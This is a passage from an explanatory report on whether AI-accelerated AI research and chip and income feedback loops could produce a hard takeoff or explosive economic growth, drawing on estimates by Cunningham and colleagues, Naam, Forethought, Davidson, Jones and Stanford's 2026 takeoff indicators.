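Nobody has measured the real effect, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. If uplift rose from 1x to 4x over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain was about 9 percent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

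Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which at this rate raises research effort by 48 percent, or a little over half a doubling. With r at 1, research effort would have to double to keep up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the acceleration was not self-sustaining over this period, even assuming a fourfold uplift, which they thought was very likely too high. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

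Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. If r is about 2.1, as Ho's estimate of software progress implies, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself at 9 percent. But if the true uplift was only twofold, as METR's survey suggests, each point added about 4 percent, which is below even the lower threshold.

The return to research could also be below 1. Cunningham and colleagues left the recent growth in coding agents out of their estimate of research effort because companies do not publish what they spend on these agents. If total effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency triples, the return is about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 22 percent.

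The table combines these possibilities. Each value is the strength of the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself above 1.

| Return to research (r) | Needed per ECI point | Twofold uplift over 16 points | Fourfold uplift | Tenfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.96 |

These values overstate the feedback loop's strength because they assume that uplift raises all research effort. If researchers' work accounts for half of that effort and experiments for the other half, every value in the table halves and none reaches 1.

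These values may also be too low because they are averages over 16 points, and the effect of the next point matters more now. Code per engineer at Anthropic more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so most of the uplift probably came from the most recent models. If all of it came in the last eight points, every value would double, exactly canceling the adjustment for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to grow, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

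The calibration assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra training compute does, which is also uncertain. If many algorithms work best in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, they would raise capability less with fixed hardware, and the threshold would be higher.

### Naam's estimate

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, who had compared AI with Intel in 2014, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns diminish sharply after impressive early results, and that each further gain takes exponentially more resources. Laboratories may therefore need better AI just to maintain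 their current pace. He also sees no sign that progress is accelerating.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues. By their own figures, the loop needs to be only 1.8 times stronger. The model gives a gap like Naam's under less generous assumptions. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and r is 1, a fourfold uplift leaves the loop about 5 times too weak, and a twofold uplift leaves it about 11 times too weak. These assumptions are reasonable, but others are too. If r is 2.1 instead, the gaps shrink to about 2.5 and 5 times.

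METR's assessment, published six weeks later, contradicts Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating, at least at Anthropic. Naam had little chance of seeing this acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the case for continuing acceleration depends on the internal models.

The size of the gap also depends on this assessment. If Cotra is right that uplift has reached about 10, and labour accounts for half of research effort, then research effort has risen about 3.2-fold, or 7 percent per point over 16 ECI points. With r at 1, the loop would need to be only about twice as strong. If Anthropic's true acceleration was 1.4, research effort rose only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point, and the loop would need to be about 5 times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's range. Anthropic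 has released better models since Opus 4.8, so capability actually rose by more than 16 points and both gaps are probably somewhat larger.

METR's findings don't show that the feedback loop has crossed the threshold. A one-time boost from AI could also produce a year of faster progress, especially at a company that keeps adding chips and staff, as Anthropic has.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires uplift to keep rising quickly, but some of its recent sources cannot continue for long. For example, OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding's share of research computing cannot happen again once that share has passed 1 percent. Further gains would have to come from more chips or from models that do more with each chip.

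## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

AI could help supply more chips, either by designing and making them or by earning the money to buy them. Each route adds a feedback loop to the software loop, and together the loops could keep AI progress accelerating even if software alone could not. But a new factory takes years to build, and most of the economy adopts new technology slowly. An acceleration that depends on chips and income could therefore be very large without being a hard takeoff.

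### Loops through chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software loop from two loops that run through hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and mine the materials for them.

The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop once AI does all the work in it. The estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

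| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, using energy available on Earth |

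The slowest loops are the most likely to accelerate. Chip research has had unusually high returns, with r at about 5, so returns could fall a long way before the loop stopped accelerating. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Forethought put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 percent for all three loops.

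Forethought also expects AI to automate the fastest loops first. AI companies can observe their own work and generate the data to automate it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

Even an excellent chip design takes time to have a large effect. The world's stock of AI computing power doubles about every seven months. If every new chip suddenly became twice as good and factories kept expanding at their present pace, total computing power after six months would be only about 45 percent higher than it would have been otherwise. The hardware loops are therefore unlikely to start a hard takeoff, but they could revive progress after a software loop had stalled. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, and a slower acceleration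 through chips follows.

### The loop through income

Better AI also earns more money, which pays for chips, data and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop can run through one company's revenue as well as the whole economy. A single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, so its loop could be strong long before AI had much effect on world output.

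Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. In the earlier case, r is 1, uplift rises fourfold over 16 ECI points, and researchers' work accounts for half of research effort, so the software loop has a strength of only 0.28. Extra income adds to this by paying for larger training runs and more experiments. With these numbers, the total passes 1 if each ECI point raises the company's budget by about 7.5 percent, which compounds to a little over threefold across the 16 points.

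That is plausible, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. However, some of that growth would have happened without better models, and investors provide most of the money these companies spend. If every company tried to expand this way, chip prices would rise until the factories caught up. Finding customers, ordering chips and building data centres also take time, which slows the loop.

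### How two weak loops can accelerate together

Feedback loops in different sectors can strengthen one another. For example, an economy might have two research sectors, AI software and chips. The table shows how much a 1 percent rise in the level of each technology adds to the flow of new improvements.

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| New software improvements | +0.8% | +0.3% |
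| New chip improvements | +0.4% | +0.7% |

Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone. If software doubles while chips stay the same, software's growth rate falls by 13 percent, and in the reverse case the growth rate of chips falls by 19 percent. But if both rise by 1 percent, the flow of improvements rises by 1.1 percent in each sector (0.8 + 0.3 for software and 0.4 + 0.7 for chips). Growth speeds up in both sectors because each flow grows faster than the stock it adds to.

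Mathematicians call the figure of 1.1 the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix (a grid of numbers like this one) multiplies a particular mix of inputs without changing their proportions, and the dominant one is the largest. For this matrix, the eigenvalues solve

λ² − 1.5λ + 0.44 = 0

which gives 1.1 and 0.4. (Here λ stands for an eigenvalue, not for the effect of extra researchers.) A network of sectors accelerates by itself if its dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

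Whether the two sectors accelerate together depends on the links between them. The software sector's own loop falls short of 1 by 0.2 and the chip sector's by 0.3, so the product of the shortfalls is 0.06. The product of the two cross-links is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Two such sectors accelerate together whenever the product of the cross-links is larger than the product of the shortfalls, as it is here. If both cross-links were half as strong, their product would be 0.03, the dominant eigenvalue would fall to 0.93 and progress would fade.

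Acceleration of this strength takes years to build up from today's pace. Algorithmic efficiency has recently doubled about every nine months and computing power about every seven. If both start by doubling in eight months, a thousandfold gain in each takes five years, the next takes two and a half years, and the one after that takes 15 months. Mathematically, both become infinite after ten years. This example assumes that better chips help research immediately, but factories have to make them first.

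### A model of the whole economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extended this reasoning to a network of research sectors covering the whole economy. Research and automation in one sector make researchers in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps getting faster, if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. Mathematically, this requires the network's dominant eigenvalue to be above 1.

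Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks AI has taken over. With historical estimates for the first two, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double the economy's steady growth rate. The effect rises steeply because each newly automated task strengthens feedback loops that are already running. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to chip research have diminished so slowly.

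Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output.

These thresholds are low largely because the model assumes that tasks combine as they would with ρ set to 0 in the earlier constant-elasticity formula, so a growing supply of AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. If some tasks are bottlenecks, each additional AI worker is worth less than the last, and the acceleration fades.

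Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are an important feature of the economy, but find that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks quickly enough, because each new task gives the growing AI workforce more to do. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on the speed of automation, which is much harder to predict than the returns to research. They also note that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach its singularity. The six-year result is therefore an example of how strong the loops could be, and even six years is much longer than a hard takeoff.

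### Weak links

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that output depends on the tasks that improve least. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of AI, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) summarize in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Even if AI automated nearly everything, growth could still be limited by the remaining tasks, which are essential and hard to speed up. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why services that barely improve, such as live music, take up a growing share of spending.

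Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies many models of the software loop, calls these tasks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still decide which calculations are worth doing. US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones thinks AI could well raise it, but only after automating the vast majority of the weak links.

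In slides published by Stanford (2026), Jones gives a striking example. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2 percent richer. This matches the constant-elasticity formula with ρ at −1. More generally, if AI provides an unlimited supply of tasks that make up a share s of output, then

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

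The table shows how much the result depends on ρ.

| Share of output from tasks in unlimited supply | Output if ρ is −1 | Output if ρ is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 98 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100,000 times |

Labour accounts for about 60 percent of US output. With ρ at −1, even unlimited labour would raise output only 2.5-fold, as much as about 46 years of 2 percent growth. With ρ at −0.2, it would raise output about 98-fold. Jones's example is therefore good evidence that better software alone would raise output little, but it does not settle what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

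Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure these effects in US history. In their model, automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines had improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. The gains from automating a task therefore build gradually, as machines keep improving at it faster than people would have.

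Jones and Tonetti's forecasts cover a very wide range. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible only after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, where AI brings the pace of Moore's law to every task. Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly because AI will automate work sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Much of the disagreement is about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which a weak-links model takes as an input.

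Weak links in the wider economy also do not necessarily slow an AI laboratory. A shortage of nurses or builders holds back national output, but it does not prevent an AI from finding a better training method. The weak links that could stop a hard takeoff are those within AI research, such as compute for experiments and human judgement.

### Land, energy and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They concluded that none was decisive and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

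Their case for such growth doesn't need a software loop. An economy cannot quickly produce more human workers, but it could build more AI workers with the income from existing ones. They estimated that hardware matching the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If that were enough to replace an average American worker, growth would exceed 30 percent a year even with no further technological progress, as long as the economy saved about a fifth of its income. This result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If each one needed ten times as much hardware, the same growth would require an impossibly high savings rate.

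A common objection is that land and natural resources would run short. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, calculated how much this would matter. If technology improves at a steady rate, long-run growth is

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ (1 − share of income from inputs that investment can increase)

Today, investment can increase machinery and buildings, which earn about a third of income, but not the number of people. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent. If machines can replace workers, only land and other natural resources remain fixed. If those resources earn 5 percent of income, the same technological progress makes output grow by 20 percent a year. Scarce land would prevent growth from accelerating forever, but the economy would still grow about 13 times as fast as it does with today's limits.

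Trammell and Korinek also found that automating production would speed up growth under a wide range of assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not. An AI that could do only research therefore might not produce explosive growth, even if it improved its own software very quickly.

Regulation is harder to quantify. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it could prevent explosive growth, but probably only with lasting cooperation between countries, because the rewards for using AI would be so large and the cost of training it keeps falling. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This kind of opposition slows the loops through chips and income much more than the software loop, which can run in existing data centres.

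### Whether research is where AI matters most

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes that AI would transform the economy mainly by speeding up research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and Epoch AI attributes only about a fifth of that growth to research and development and around half to giving workers more equipment. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, probably five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research does. Companies would therefore earn more by using AI to do ordinary jobs than to do research.

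Epoch AI also argues that ordinary jobs will be easier to automate than research. It looked at 14 tasks medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of them. The others required skills such as handling tissue samples and directing long studies. By the time AI could do all of this, it would already have replaced many other workers. Epoch AI therefore expects a takeoff to spread across the economy over several years and be obvious to everyone, because people would lose their jobs before research accelerated.

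The argument about value is convincing, although the fivefold figure is uncertain. If all growth in the economy's efficiency came from research, as some economists assume, labour would have only about twice the effect of research. But AI research could still be automated first. AI researchers don't handle physical samples such as tissue, and they can test much of their work by running code. Companies may also invest in research that brings in no immediate income, as OpenAI already does on a large scale.

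So far, AI has changed its developers' work much more than most other work. Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. The difference is large, even though the executives' answers may be out of date and the increase in code overstates the engineers' gain in productivity.

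### How capability could leap while output barely moves

Even if the software loop did accelerate, economic output might not grow faster. One reason is that AI could improve mainly at the narrow skills that help AI research, rather than at a broad range of skills. This is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems.

In the model from Cunningham and colleagues, progress in AI research could then speed up while gains in the broad abilities that matter to the economy slow down. Suppose the software loop has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad abilities by 0.2 percent, perhaps because AI lacks data about other kinds of work. The figure for broad abilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so they improve more and more slowly.

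Slow adoption could have the same effect even if AI became better at everything. Suppose AI goes from human-level to far superhuman in six months, and using it fully would raise output by 50 percent. If firms take ten years to adopt it at a steady pace, annual growth is about 4 percentage points higher, and output is only about 2 percent higher at the end of the six months. Growth might even fall at first, as firms spend time and money reorganizing. A laboratory could also keep its best model for its own research, and the model would then add almost nothing to measured output.

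Official output statistics can miss part of AI's value even after people have adopted it. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and the total was well above what AI companies earn.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

American output was still growing at around its historical average rate in June 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

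Much of the recent growth has come from building AI rather than using it. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) reports that AI-related investment accounts for a large share of American growth. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. A new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive.

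Productivity is a better test of whether AI is producing economic gains. If AI had already made most workers much more productive, growth in output per hour should have sped up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break from recent levels of growth.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, including output and productivity, because they should change if AI starts to drive explosive growth. The lab compares each indicator's average over the past year with the range expected if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level. A value above 95 percent of that range counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between 80 and 95 percent counts as mild evidence. The table shows the readings from June 2026.

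| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and overall efficiency; real interest rates; energy use; two measures of how much spending goes to capital along supply chains |

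The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". The two strong readings are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because both indicators were already rising before 2020. The test compares them with their 2010 levels, so an old trend that continues can count as strong evidence.

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders who foresee explosive growth should demand higher interest rates. Real rates were high in June but within their historical range, so investors as a group did not seem to expect such growth. They could be wrong, and few of them can see what AI laboratories are doing internally.

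These figures are good evidence that an economic takeoff had not begun by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about a hard takeoff driven by software, because a laboratory that spent three months improving its own models on chips it already rented would hardly change the figures.
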